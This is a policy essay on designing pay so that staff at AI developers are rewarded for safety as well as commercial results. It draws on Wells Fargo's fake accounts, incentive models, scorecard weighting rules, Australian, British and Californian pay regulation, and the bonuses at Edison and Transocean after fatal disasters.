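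Thousands of Wells Fargo employees met their sales goals by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. They forged signatures, created PINs for unauthorised debit cards and moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look active. The Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* dates these practices, known inside the bank as "gaming", from 2002 to 2016.

The bank's own analysis of May 2011 to July 2015 found 1,534,280 deposit accounts that customers may not have authorised, according to the consent order of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2016). Employees had also submitted 565,443 credit-card applications that may have lacked consent, Mortgage Daily reported. About 85,000 of the deposit accounts produced roughly $2 million in fees, and about 14,000 of the card accounts produced another $403,145. Most of the accounts earned the bank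 no fees, but they counted towards sales goals.

In September 2016 the CFPB fined Wells Fargo $100 million. The bank also paid $35 million to another federal regulator and $50 million to the city and county of Los Angeles. In February 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion more, including $500 million for investors, to settle criminal and civil investigations.

In the model's terms, selling accounts was the measured task and serving customers' needs was largely the unmeasured one. Besides neglecting customers, the employees faked the measured result, and some altered customers' contact details so that colleagues couldn't reach them for satisfaction surveys. Basing bonuses partly on customer satisfaction would have given employees another reason to alter those details. An AI developer faces a similar danger if the people who earn money from a launch can influence the safety tests.

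Leaders of the bank's retail division knew about the gaming as early as 2002, and knew that sales goals and management pressure were making it worse. According to the Department of Justice, they played down the problem to the board and blamed individual misconduct instead of the sales model. Employees faced both bonuses and pressure, so the effects of the two can't be separated. But the case shows that a company can fail to correct a harmful target for more than a decade after managers notice the harm.

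### Why is it hard for one company to change alone?

A company that sees these problems could pay less for commercial results and more in salary. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) explains why competition for talented staff can make this expensive. In its model, each worker has one task that the employer can measure and another, such as managing risk, that it can't. Some workers are more talented at the measured task, but employers can't tell in advance which ones.

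Suppose one engineer applying for a job would produce $3 million of measured results a year and another would produce $2 million. Rival companies pay half of measured results, so the engineers could earn $1.5 million and $1 million there. A cautious company wants to pay only 20%, or $600,000 and $400,000. To match the stronger engineer's outside offer, it must add a salary of $900,000. But with the same salary, the weaker engineer earns $1.3 million, which is $300,000 more than rivals pay.

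The cautious company would attract many weaker applicants and overpay each of them. If it lowered the salary to $600,000, the weaker engineer would earn the same as elsewhere, but the stronger one would earn $300,000 less than rivals offer and would probably leave. A high bonus rate avoids this problem because it is worth more to the stronger engineer. Competing companies therefore push bonuses for talented staff above the level that is best for employers and staff together, and those staff shift effort away from the unmeasured task.

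Deferral and clawback are hard for one company to adopt alone for the same reason. In a version of the model where companies can reward both tasks, though imperfectly, each company would like to use more long-term incentives but would lose too much by doing so while its rivals don't.

Former Citigroup chief executive Sandy Weill described the pressure when he told the US commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis, "if I don't do it, then the people are going to leave my place". Bénabou and Tirole also cite a study of two episodes of deregulation that increased competition in US banking and finance. In both, the variable part of executives' pay rose and the fixed part fell.

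In the model, a moderate amount of competition gives the best result. Too much competition pushes bonuses too high, while a single dominant employer sets them too low for less talented staff. If employers could see talent directly, competition would raise salaries without changing bonus rates. AI developers may know more about candidates than the model's employers do, because they can read published papers and code, but much of a researcher's best work stays inside the company where they did it.

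The argument also fits individual bonuses better than shares. A rise in the share price benefits strong and weak engineers equally if they hold the same number of shares, so ordinary equity awards do less to separate the two groups. Microsoft's extra stock awards for the strongest performers in Azure fit the argument more closely. But any AI developer that makes its share awards conditional on safety can lose recruits to a rival that offers similar awards without the condition.

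Bénabou and Tirole find, however, that competition does no harm, and may even help, when workers are equally talented but differ in how much they care about the unmeasured task. If safety-minded researchers are as productive as others, an AI developer whose pay depends less on commercial targets may lose fewer good people than the example of the two engineers suggests.

A rule that applies to every company would remove much of the disadvantage of acting alone. In Bénabou and Tirole's basic model, a regulator can restore the right balance by capping bonuses, provided companies don't find other ways to compete for talent. A slide version of their paper lists some ways companies might do so, including weak clawback and easier terms for leaving. A cap that pushed companies towards these could do more harm than good.

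### Does the market already reward safety?

So far the model has treated safety work as something that earns the company no revenue, which is often untrue. Business customers don't want a model that leaks their data or gives their clients dangerous advice, so careful testing can help sales. Suppose each unit of safety effort also adds s units to the commercial result. The product lead then earns s × b₁ for it even without a safety bonus, and the formula becomes

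t₂ = (b₂ + (s − k) × b₁) ÷ (1 − k²).

If s is greater than k, a stronger commercial bonus leads to more safety work. If s is smaller, it still draws effort away.

Commercial targets are less likely to draw effort away from safety when customers suffer the harm themselves and can check the product. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that contracts for commercial buildings often reward timely completion, while contracts for home improvements rarely do. They suggest that commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so a bonus for speed is less likely to produce careless work. Large customers of AI developers could likewise write security standards into their contracts.

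But a company that uses a model for bookkeeping gains little if the model also refuses to help criminals attack a hospital. It has little reason to pay more for that protection, even if the attack would hit a thousand hospitals. For this kind of safety work, s may be close to zero however large the harm.

Most of the people who make decisions at AI developers are shareholders, so they bear some of the cost of accidents. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of ownership supports this point with the example of fast-food chains. Franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, but they also own much of the restaurant's future value, which gives them a reason to look after the restaurant. Managers of company-owned restaurants don't have that stake and typically receive no bonus based on sales or profit. Shares in an AI developer can give its decision-makers a similar reason to look after the company.

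Wells Fargo's owners did eventually pay, through a $3 billion settlement. This was about 15% of the bank's $19.5 billion profit for the previous year, according to The Nation Thailand's *Wells Fargo reaches $3 billion settlement with DOJ, SEC over fake-accounts scandal* (2020), and far more than the fees from the unauthorised accounts. But the settlement came 18 years after managers first knew of the practice. By then, an employee could have earned and spent many bonuses.

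Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their losses from a very large harm can be far smaller than the harm itself. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $1 billion. Even if investors knew the risk exactly, the share price would reflect at most a tenth of the expected damage.

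The same gap affects how a company sets its bonuses. If one unit of safety effort also prevents harm worth e to outsiders, the commercial pay rate that is best for everyone, including outsiders, is B₁ − k × (B₂ + e). A company that counts only its own gains leaves out e and so pays too much for commercial results. Bénabou and Tirole leave such harm out of their main analysis and note that including it would strengthen their conclusion.

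Staff may care about safety without being paid for it. Bénabou and Tirole's version of this motivation, v, includes conscience, concern for reputation and fear of personal legal liability. In the earlier example with v = 0.6, staff still put some effort into safety at a commercial pay rate of 1 and stop only at 1.2. A conscientious product lead may well agree to the extra weeks of testing when the bonus at stake is small.

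Concern for safety that staff aren't paid for is most reliable when they can see who might get hurt and how their own work matters. It is unlikely to grow in proportion to the harm, since few people care a thousand times as much about an accident that hurts a thousand times as many people. A catastrophe could also harm employees and their families, which gives them a personal reason for caution that Wells Fargo's employees did not have. But they would bear only a tiny part of the harm, while they would receive the whole bonus for launching on time.

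## How can safety and commercial scores be combined?

A board that wants both safety and revenue needs a rule that turns two scores into one bonus. Suppose the product lead has a target bonus of 100 and scores 140% on commercial performance and 40% on safety. The commercial score here combines revenue and profit.

### Six rules for the same results

The modifier in the table multiplies the commercial score by the safety score, but never by less than 0.8. The gate pays the commercial score in full if the safety score is at least 50%, and nothing otherwise. The last column shows the bonus the lead would have received if they had put more effort into safety and ended the year with scores of 130% and 50%.

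| Rule | Bonus | Gain from one more commercial point | Gain from one more safety point | Bonus at 130% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 80/20 | 120 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 114 |
| Weighted sum, 50/50 | 90 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 90 |
| Scores multiplied | 56 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 65 |
| Lower of the two scores | 40 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Modifier with a floor of 0.8 | 112 | 0.8 | 0 | 104 |
| Gate at 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 130 |

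Under the 80/20 sum, the lead earns a fifth more than the target bonus despite the poor safety score. A commercial point adds four times as much to the bonus as a safety point, whether the safety score is 90% or 10%, so a lead who neglects safety can keep making up for lost safety points at the same rate. Even with a safety score of zero, a commercial score of 125% brings the full target bonus. If revenue alone set the commercial score and the scale reached 200% at 5% above target, beating the revenue target by 1.25% would be enough.

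With equal weights, a point on the safety score counts as much as a point on the commercial score. But a commercial score of 200% would still make up for a safety score of zero.

Multiplying the scores gives the lead the most reason to work on whichever score is lower. With a commercial score of 140% and a safety score of 40%, an extra safety point raises pay three and a half times as much as an extra commercial point. The drawback is that luck affects pay more. Two scores of 140% produce a payout of 196%, compared with 140% under a weighted sum, and two scores of 60% produce 36% instead of 60%.

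Paying on the lower score goes further, because extra commercial work earns nothing while the safety score is lower. In the two-task model with k = 0.5, paying 2 for each unit of the lower result produces an effort of 0.67 on each task, the same as paying 1 for each unit of both. The schemes differ when the tasks compete more closely and the company slightly misjudges the rates. At k = 0.95, a commercial rate of 1 and a safety rate of 0.9 produce no safety effort, whereas pay based on the lower result still keeps the two efforts equal. But a lead with an unlucky safety score late in the year has no financial reason to do more commercial work.

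The modifier fails to motivate the leads whose safety scores most need to improve. A lead with a safety score of 40% would have to gain 40 points before the bonus rose at all, and would lose no bonus if the score fell to zero. Between 80% and 100%, each safety point is worth 1.4, so the rule motivates people who are already fairly careful.

With the gate, ten more safety points would raise the result from zero to 140, and further points would add nothing. A lead at 48% has a very strong reason to improve safety, or to dispute the score with whoever calculates it, but one at 10% in October has already lost the bonus. A gate works better for a requirement that staff can always meet, such as finishing a mandatory test, than for a score that moves by small amounts and partly by chance.

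### How much weight should safety have?

If a company chooses a weighted sum, it still has to choose the weights. Gibbons and Kaplan, in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, describe a simple model that helps with this. An employee puts effort a₁ into one task and a₂ into another. The employee's real contribution, y, and measured performance, p, are

y = f₁ × a₁ + f₂ × a₂ + chance

p = g₁ × a₁ + g₂ × a₂ + chance.

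The f's are what each task is really worth, and the g's are how much each task raises the measure. The company pays a salary plus b × p. Drawn as arrows, (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂) have an angle θ between them, and the best bonus rate is

b = (length of f ÷ length of g) × cos θ.

The angle corresponds to Baker's distortion, and it is zero when the measure rewards the tasks in proportion to their real value.

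If the tasks don't compete (k = 0) and nobody minds risk, a company that sets b this way gets a share cos²θ of the largest gain it could make. Suppose a unit of safety effort is worth as much as a unit of commercial effort, and each raises its own score by the same amount. A purely commercial scorecard is then 45 degrees off and achieves 50% of the possible gain. A scorecard weighted 80% commercial and 20% safety is 31 degrees off and achieves 74%, and a 50/50 scorecard achieves all of it. The 80/20 split would achieve the full gain if safety effort were worth a quarter as much as commercial effort.

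This makes a small safety weight look better than it is. With k = 0.5, someone who works only for the money puts no effort into safety when its weight is 20%. The model is more useful for checking what a board believes. A board that chooses 80% commercial and 20% safety implicitly values safety work at a quarter of commercial work, unless it thinks an hour's work moves the safety score much more than the commercial score. If the board counts the harm that outsiders would suffer, it may find that valuation hard to defend.

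### Stated and effective weights

A safety score with a 20% weight can account for much less than 20% of the differences in pay if it varies less than the commercial score. Suppose the commercial score typically lands 25 points above or below its average, and the safety score only 5. The commercial score then moves the bonus by 0.8 × 25 = 20 points, and the safety score moves it by 0.2 × 5 = 1 point. On the lead's $60,000 target bonus, that is $12,000 compared with $600.

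Safety therefore accounts for 1/21 of the combined movement, or just under 5%. The board would need to give safety a stated weight of about 56% to raise that share to 20%, and 83% to raise it to half.

Satya Nadella's bonus as Microsoft's CEO depends on both a financial score and an operational score. Between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, a lower financial score took almost 15 points off the bonus, while the operational score stayed the same even though it included security for the first time. Two years are too few to tell how much the operational score normally varies.

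Safety scores can vary little even when the incentive is strong. They may bunch together because the target is easy or assessors dislike giving bad marks, or because everyone does the work and would lose money by stopping. A board can tell these apart by asking what a careless team would score. If a team that skipped half its tests would still get 90%, the pay tied to safety is mostly fixed. If that team would get 30%, the scheme may be working well even though nobody scores that low.

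If the target is too easy, the board can make the scale steeper. The lead's target is 18 finished reviews out of 20, and a scale that paid nothing for 16 reviews would reduce the lead's pay much more for each missed review than one that paid nothing for 10. Like a higher weight, though, a steeper scale also increases the effect of bad luck.

### When supervisors choose the weights

A company can also let its managers judge how much each measure should count. A large international retail bank, which researchers call Global Financial Services, did this with a balanced scorecard for bonuses. Ittner, Larcker and Meyer studied the plan over several years in *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures* (2003). They compared the weights that supervisors had in effect used with two predictions from economics and six from psychology about which measures would count most.

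Supervisors gave financial measures more weight than non-financial ones, according to a summary by Martin, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida. They also gave more weight to measures with targets. They did not favour the non-financial measures that best forecast later financial results, although economics predicts that they would. Among financial and customer measures, objective ones counted for more than subjective ones, and external ones for more than internal ones. Strategy measures did not follow these patterns.

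Discretion let supervisors ignore measures on the scorecard, consider other factors and change the criteria from one period to the next. Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

This was one bank, and its supervisors may sometimes have had good reasons for departing from the scorecard. But a safety score at an AI developer would often have the features that counted against a measure there: it is non-financial, comes from inside the company and may rest on someone's opinion. *Interpreting the balanced scorecard* (Rich, 2007) likewise found that managers who receive no weights apply their own and are unlikely to use every measure in front of them. A board that leaves the weights open can't assume its managers will treat safety and revenue equally.

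Gibbons and Kaplan argue for letting managers use their judgement. A formula can use only results that an auditor could check, but a manager may know, for example, that the two reviews a product lead skipped were the important ones. In their model, a company can base a discretionary bonus on such knowledge only if both sides care enough about their future dealings to keep an unwritten promise. Such a promise is less reliable with a researcher who expects to join a rival next year.

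They also think that much of a scorecard's value comes from the arguments managers have while writing it. They quote Brian Baker, who ran Mobil's US marketing and refining business and believed that a competitor given Mobil's scorecard couldn't have made it work. An AI developer that copied another company's safety measures might have the same problem.

In an exchange quoted in Meyer's *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (2002), Kaplan advises companies to use a new scorecard's measures for several months, or even a year, before tying pay to them. That wait is a problem for AI developers, because a dangerous-capability evaluation may be out of date within a year.

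One compromise is to fix the weight and let people judge only the score. For example, the board could commit in advance to a 40% weight for safety, and an assessor would decide how well the team did its safety work. Managers could still be too generous, but they couldn't quietly cut the weight for safety to 5% that year.

### Australia's attempt to fix the weights

A regulator can set the weights for a whole industry. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) tried to do so for banks, insurers and pension funds after a Royal Commission had investigated misconduct in the financial sector. APRA's *Strengthening prudential requirements for remuneration* (2019) proposed that financial measures make up no more than 50% of the criteria for variable pay, and any single financial measure no more than 25%. The product lead's scorecard, with 50% on revenue and 30% on profit, would have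 broken both limits.

Australian banks at the time typically gave financial measures 50% of the weight in annual bonuses and 100% in long-term awards. If a chief executive's long-term award was twice the size of the bonus, about 83% of the total depended on financial measures. APRA also looked at 17 large banks abroad. The British ones gave non-financial measures 25% to 50% of the weight, averaging around 40%. The regulator acknowledged there was no consensus on the right balance and called an equal split a reasonable starting point.

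The industry disliked the plan. The pay consultancy Guerdon Associates counted 74 substantive submissions and gathered that they didn't support it (*APRA pay regulation Draft CPS 511 submissions*, 2019). An investor's article in Firstlinks, *APRA's executive remuneration changes are unwelcome*, argued that playing down objective financial measures would harm investors and the public, and that active shareholders would achieve better results. APRA's chair, Wayne Byres, suspected that large investors objected because they had helped design the existing schemes to suit themselves.

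Some investors worried that executives would receive high non-financial scores while shareholders lost money. APRA answered that boards could reduce the weight of non-financial measures when financial results were bad. This would be a poor solution for safety, because the weight would fall when the company is short of money, which is when staff are most tempted to skip a test.

Another problem was that a cap on financial measures only works with a scorecard, and some firms preferred to rely on board discretion and modifiers. APRA's existing rules already required firms to be able to cut senior staff's variable pay to zero. In its revised draft, APRA dropped the cap and instead required firms to give non-financial measures "material weight". Guerdon Associates' *APRA releases revised draft remuneration regulation for banks, insurers and superannuation funds* pointed out that the draft didn't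 define "material".

APRA's binding standard requires larger institutions to give non-financial measures material weight in every component of a person's performance-related variable pay. *Prudential practice guide CPG 511 Remuneration* (2026), updated in May, still gives no figure for that weight, but it describes how a careful board would set it. The weight should be large enough to influence decisions, and strong financial results should not overshadow it. The firm should be able to say how much the non-financial measures can change pay. A gate or modifier that the firm uses only after serious incidents would probably not be enough.

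The 80/20 sum fails the test of overshadowing because the lead gets 120 despite a safety score of 40%. Equal weights pass in this example but would fail if the commercial score reached 160%, which would bring the bonus back to target. A board could fix a weighted sum by capping the commercial score at 100% until safety reaches its target. With 80/20 weights, the lead would then get 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88.

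The abandoned cap was easy to check, but it controlled only the stated weight. A bank could have complied by giving 50% of the weight to measures on which everyone scored close to 100%. The current guide comes much closer to controlling the effective weight, but it needs a regulator willing to examine how pay actually varies. An AI developer that voluntarily promised "material weight" would have no such regulator, so it would be promising very little. Its promise would be more convincing if it published a minimum weight and the range of safety scores its staff received.

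Neither version is purely about safety. The guide's examples of non-financial measures include customer satisfaction and employee engagement, although it warns firms not to let these crowd out risk management. A similar rule for AI developers would have to name safety specifically. Otherwise a company could fill half of its scorecard with user satisfaction, which might be high even if its model is dangerous.

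### How shares outweigh the scorecard

APRA's requirement covers every component of performance pay because someone with a balanced bonus can also receive a much larger award that depends only on financial results. If the product lead also has shares worth $1 million, a 5% rise in the share price is worth $50,000, while the 20% safety weight determines $12,000 of the lead's bonus.

Even if the whole bonus depended on safety, a 6% rise in the share price would be worth as much. At Anthropic, the stock expense still to be recorded in June 2026 averaged about $4.5 million per employee. A $12,000 safety payment would equal a share price change of less than 0.3% on that amount.

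This comparison overstates the temptation for most staff, because the temptation depends on how much their own decisions change the share price. An engineer who spends an extra day on testing has no noticeable effect on it, but a product lead who delays an important model might. If a six-week delay lowered the share price by 1.2%, it would cost the lead $12,000, as much as the entire safety part of the bonus.

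Boards could choose bonus measures to offset what executives gain from their shares. Ittner, Larcker and Rajan (1997) studied chief executives' bonus contracts and found no evidence that boards do this. The size of the chief executive's shareholding relative to salary and bonus had no detectable effect on the use of non-financial measures. Companies used more non-financial measures when they were more heavily regulated, followed a strategy of innovation or had noisier financial results.

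The most direct remedy is to put a safety condition on the shares. If a fifth of the lead's $1 million award depended on the same safety score as the bonus, $212,000 would depend on safety instead of $12,000. A score of 40% would cost the lead $127,200 instead of $7,200. But any error in the score would also cost almost 18 times as much, and staff would have far more reason to manipulate it. The condition would not cover shares that people already own, including the founders' stakes.

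Longer holding periods give hidden problems time to come to light, but they don't reduce what an executive paid in shares gains from a rise in the share price. In an example from APRA's guide, a chief executive with an award of $1 million receives $400,000 in the first year and $200,000 in each of the fourth, fifth and sixth years. A holding period is more useful when the company can also cancel the unpaid part.

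A company can also pay more in salary and less in shares. If the lead had shares worth $240,000, a 5% rise would bring $12,000, the same amount that depends on safety. In the Australian debate, *Governance Update September 2019* (2019), from the consultancy Geoff Nunn & Associates, advised companies to reduce both equity and the part of pay at risk. It argued that new non-financial targets would at best send a mixed message if companies kept paying in equity.

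APRA's guide is more favorable to equity, saying it can encourage prudent long-term decisions. That holds when the company bears the losses, as a bank does with bad loans. The larger worry with a dangerous AI model is harm to outsiders, so the consultancy's advice fits AI developers better.

Fixed pay also has drawbacks. A young company may not have the cash for it, and the most talented staff may prefer a rival's shares. In 2019, APRA decided not to prescribe the split between fixed and variable pay because it saw too little evidence that such rules improve pay practices and some evidence that firms get around them. A company that changes its pay voluntarily has less reason to evade the change.

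### Team scores and individual scores

The company also has to decide whether the score should measure each person's safety work or the whole team's. Suppose the lead belongs to a team of 50 people, and $12,000 of each person's bonus depends on safety. If the lead's extra work raises their individual score by 10 points, they earn another $1,200. If the same work counts only towards the team's average, that average rises by 0.2 points and the lead earns another $24.

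The mismatch is worst when the company measures commercial results for each person but safety for the whole team. Even with equal weights, an hour of safety work would pay a fiftieth as much as an hour of commercial work. In the two-task model, that is too little to motivate any safety work unless the tasks hardly compete.

*Multitasking and the Benefits of Objective Performance Measurement* reports a field experiment in a retail bank. The bank measured profit only by branch, and managers used their judgement to divide bonuses among staff. Managers in some branches then received figures for individual employees. Effort and financial results improved in those branches, mainly the larger ones, where one person's contribution is presumably harder to see. Much of the gain came from higher sales of non-core products.

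At an AI developer, better individual measures of commercial work might draw even more effort away from safety. But the increase in non-core sales suggests that people also take up neglected work once managers can see who does it, so safety tests could get more effort too. The experiment measured only profit, so it can't show which effect would be stronger.

In its guide, APRA expects firms to base a person's measures on risks that the person can influence, alone or as part of a team. It accepts measures for a whole division or company only where the individual has reasonable control over the result. By that standard, a company-wide count of incidents suits the chief executive better than a junior engineer.

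Individual scores also have drawbacks. An engineer who spends a day checking a colleague's safeguards may get no credit for it, and a dangerous model usually results from several people's decisions. A team score gives everyone a reason to help, but it also means that a person who reports a problem lowers the bonuses of 49 colleagues. A company could score individuals on the tests and fixes they are responsible for, and use team scores for work that people must do together, such as rehearsing the response to a serious incident. Neither score should fall just because someone reported a problem.

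## Can safety results override financial ones?

A weighted sum lets a good year for revenue make up for a bad year for safety. An override prevents that, and financial regulators in the UK and Australia already expect banks to have one. California has a similar rule for power companies. All three leave a lot to the company's board, which may use its power only mildly, as one did after a deadly fire near Los Angeles.

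### British banks

Two regulators write the pay rules for large British banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is responsible for the banks' financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for how they treat customers and behave in markets. The PRA's binding rule 15.4 requires a bank that pays for performance to consider non-financial as well as financial criteria when it assesses an employee, but it sets no minimum weight for the non-financial ones.

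In guidance that took effect on 16 October 2025, the FCA (2025) considers that non-financial results "should override metrics of financial performance where appropriate", because poor risk management or bad behaviour can endanger the firm. It also expects measures of conduct to make up a "substantial portion" of the non-financial criteria.

Conduct may still be a small part of the bonus. If a bank gives non-financial measures a weight of 40% and conduct makes up half of that, conduct has a weight of 20%. Someone who cheats customers but sells a lot could still earn a large bonus, so in serious cases a rule that lets conduct override financial results matters more than the weight conduct is given.

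The override is guidance, so it isn't itself binding. The FCA's *Senior Management Arrangements, Systems and Controls (Remuneration Codes and Consequential Amendments) Instrument* (2025), which introduced the current text, marks each paragraph R for a rule or G for guidance, and the override is marked G. A bank that departs from guidance doesn't automatically break a rule, though it may have to persuade the regulator that it met the rule some other way. The FCA also expects a bank to be able to list every risk adjustment it has made to pay, and to explain and quantify those that involved discretion. A supervisor can therefore ask why a particular trader still received a bonus after a bad year.

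### Australian banks, insurers and pension funds

Australia's binding standard, CPS 511, is more definite about when a firm must act. As APRA's *CPG 511 Remuneration* (2026) explains, the firm must take reasonable steps to reduce variable pay after any of the following:

- misconduct that leads to significant adverse outcomes
- a significant failure to manage financial or non-financial risk
- a significant breach of compliance, accountability or fitness obligations
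- a significant error or misstatement in the criteria used to set the pay
- significant adverse outcomes for customers, beneficiaries or counterparties

The reduction must be proportionate to the severity of the case. A firm can apply it with a modifier that goes down to zero. APRA recommends a written severity scale with example cases, so that similar failures lead to similar cuts. The scale should cover what the person failed to do as well as what they did.

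All five triggers include the word "significant", and someone still has to decide what that means. APRA tries to make that decision harder to avoid. It expects senior risk staff to contribute directly to the assessment, and it warns boards against waiting until a problem becomes public or excusing a bad outcome because people meant well. Firms should also record when they considered a cut and decided against it. If firms published those records, outsiders could work out how often boards use their powers.

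### California's power companies

California passed its rule in 2019, after power lines had started a series of fires. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1054* (2019), a power company can apply each year for a safety certificate, which requires a state-approved pay structure for its executives. The current wording, in the California Legislature's *Public Utilities Code section 8389*, requires the structure to "promote safety as a priority" and use measurable, enforceable targets. Under the same section, a company "may" make all of its executives' incentive pay depend on safety results, and may cancel all of that pay if it "causes" a catastrophic wildfire that kills at least one person.

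The word "may" means that a company can obtain approval without either condition. The law also requires companies to hold or defer long-term pay for at least three years, but they can pay it in shares and base it on the company's long-term value. Executives therefore have to wait for this pay, but they won't necessarily lose any of it because of poor safety results.

The certificate is worth a great deal to the company. To recover its costs after a fire, a power company normally has to prove that it acted reasonably. If it has a certificate, the state presumes that it did, and the company has to prove it only if someone else first raises serious doubt. A company that acted reasonably doesn't have to repay the state wildfire fund for the claims the fund covered. Even if the company acted unreasonably, the certificate may limit what it repays.

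The state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, or Energy Safety, reviews the pay structures but doesn't set or approve the executives' salaries. When it approved four companies' structures, it noted that an approved structure meets two of the seven conditions for a certificate. According to its *Executive Compensation* page, Energy Safety adopted guidelines for the structures on 3 April 2025 and published a draft of the next version on 11 May 2026. It asked for comments on the draft by 1 June.

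Energy Safety wants stronger legal requirements. In 2025, safety accounted for only 7.3% to 8.1% of the total pay structure of Southern California Edison's executives, according to the agency's *SB 254 Resiliency Study Submission to the California Earthquake Authority* (2026). At San Diego Gas & Electric it accounted for 9.5% to 11.1%. Both companies had included safety in the annual bonus but not in long-term awards. Only Pacific Gas & Electric had included it in both.

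| | UK banks | Australian financial firms | California power companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Poor risk management or conduct, "where appropriate" | At least five listed kinds of failure or harm | A deadly catastrophic wildfire, if the company adopts this condition |
| Who decides | The firm, which should be able to explain its decision to the FCA | The board, with advice from risk staff | The board, under a structure the state has approved |
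| Size of the cut | Not fixed | In proportion to severity, down to zero | Up to all incentive pay |
| Later cuts | Deferral of at least four years for senior risk-takers, with malus, and clawback for at least seven | Deferral, malus and clawback | Long-term pay held or deferred for three years, with no malus required by the section |

### Edison's bonuses after the Eaton fire

A fire that broke out in Eaton Canyon, near Los Angeles, on 7 January 2025 killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 buildings. Southern California Edison has acknowledged that its equipment may have started the fire. Its parent company, Edison International, had a 2025 bonus plan that gave safety more weight than most plans do. Safety and resilience goals had a weight of 50% at the parent and 55% at the power company.

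Under the plan's "foundational" goals, the board could also reduce or cancel bonuses after an employee's death, a serious injury to the public from a system failure, or a significant breach of the rules. Edison International's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) records "no qualifying events" for the year and no deduction. The rest of the safety section scored 75 points against a target of 50.

Part of that score came from counting fires. Edison's equipment started 29 reportable fires in high-risk areas, compared with a target of 37, and this earned the maximum of 12 points. A fire that crews put out in ten minutes counts the same as one that destroys a town. Edison also earned full target points for notifying customers about deliberate power cuts. In January, the month of the fire, it notified 95% of affected customers once the power was off, below the plan's minimum of 96%, though its results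 for the rest of the year were perfect.

Overall, the parent company scored 140%. For Pedro Pizarro, its chief executive, the formula gave

$1,417,041 salary × 135% target × 140% company score × 100% individual score = $2.68 million.

The board then used its discretion to cut the bonus by 40%, to $1.61 million. It made similar cuts for the chief executive and chief operating officer of Southern California Edison, and the three reductions totaled about $1.76 million. The parent company's finance chief kept her full bonus of $1.21 million.

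After the 40% cut, Pizarro still received 84% of his target bonus, because the bonus would otherwise have been 140% of target. His total pay rose by 20% to $16.6 million, according to Petersen's *Edison executive pay soars despite devastating Eaton fire*. The cut made his total pay about 6% lower than it would otherwise have been, almost the same proportion as Satya Nadella gave up at Microsoft after its security failures.

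Pizarro supported the cut but said it did not reflect on the company's performance or the executives' (Insurance Journal, 2026). The board agreed, and believes Edison will be able to show that it managed the transmission lines as a reasonable company would. With hundreds of lawsuits pending, the board had a reason to present the pay cut as sympathy, because the victims' lawyers might have quoted in court any finding that a system failure hurt the public. An AI developer facing claims over a dangerous model would have the same reason not to use its safety gate.

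The board also pointed out that the executives had already lost money on their shares. The awards they held before the fire had lost nearly 40% of their value by February 2026. This is a fair point, and Pizarro probably lost more on his shares than from the cut to his bonus. But the share price fell largely because investors feared Edison would have to pay for the damage, and the 2019 law limits what it pays. Petersen (2026) reports in *Wildfire victims decry state law protecting utilities from cost of disasters* that Edison expects to pay little or nothing. Its profit more than tripled in 2025, to $4.5 billion, which Petersen attributes to the law's protections and higher electricity prices.

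California thus asked companies to add a safety incentive to executives' pay and in return reduced what a disaster would cost shareholders. For executives paid mostly in shares, the second change could easily weaken the incentive to prevent a disaster by more than the first strengthened it. A government that offered AI developers legal protection in exchange for approved pay schemes would risk the same result.

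### Should the cut be automatic?

Transocean's 2010 executive bonuses show how badly a safety formula can fail when nobody overrides it. The company owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded that April and killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The safety part of the bonus depended on the rate of recordable incidents across the company's fleet and on how severe those incidents could have been. Both figures were good that year. Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety and paid its executives about two-thirds of the maximum safety bonus. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

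The company's board had used its discretion to withhold executives' bonuses for 2009 after four deaths, but it did not do so in the year of the worst accident. A rule that automatically cancelled the safety bonus after any death would have applied in both years.

The Edison case shows the weakness of automatic triggers. The California law's condition depends on whether the company "causes" the fire, and state investigators had not published the cause when the board set bonuses 13 months after the fire. A strict trigger would have either left the bonuses alone until the investigation ended or punished executives for something the company might not have done. Discretion let the board act before the cause was known, but it also let the board choose an amount it was comfortable with.

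Edison's plan allows the board to cancel annual bonuses if core earnings fall below $1.898 billion, but its safety gate has no numerical threshold, only a list of events and the board's assessment of the circumstances. Even a rough scale, such as a 50% cut for one death and 100% for several, would have made it harder for the board to record no deduction.

A board can combine the two approaches by making the cut automatic and keeping the power to reverse it. If a listed event happens, the bonus falls to zero unless the directors vote to restore some of it and publish their reasons. This reverses the default under ordinary discretion, where executives receive the full bonus if the board does nothing.

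### Deferral, malus and clawback in practice

Investigations take time. The first trial over the Eaton fire will not start until January 2027, almost a year after Edison set the bonuses. APRA's solution is for firms to make an initial cut promptly and a final one when the full impact is known. A firm would normally suspend payment of a person's variable pay while they are under investigation.

This works only if the company still has the money. If Edison had deferred half of Pizarro's reduced bonus for three years, its board would still control about $800,000 when the first verdicts arrive. It can recover cash it has already paid only if a clawback policy covers the case. Edison has a policy for accounting restatements and separate terms for misconduct, but an honest but serious maintenance failure might fall under neither.

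Wells Fargo used both methods after the scandal over unauthorised accounts. In September 2016 its independent directors cancelled about $41 million of share awards that its chief executive, John Stumpf, had not yet earned. In April 2017 they took back another $28 million that the bank had already paid him. The directors acted only after regulators had announced their fines, although bank leaders had known about the problem for 14 years. APRA warns against this kind of delay.

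Malus is easier to enforce than clawback, which may mean suing a former colleague who has spent the money. APRA expects firms to include malus and clawback terms in their contracts and pay policies in advance, so that they have a legal basis to act.

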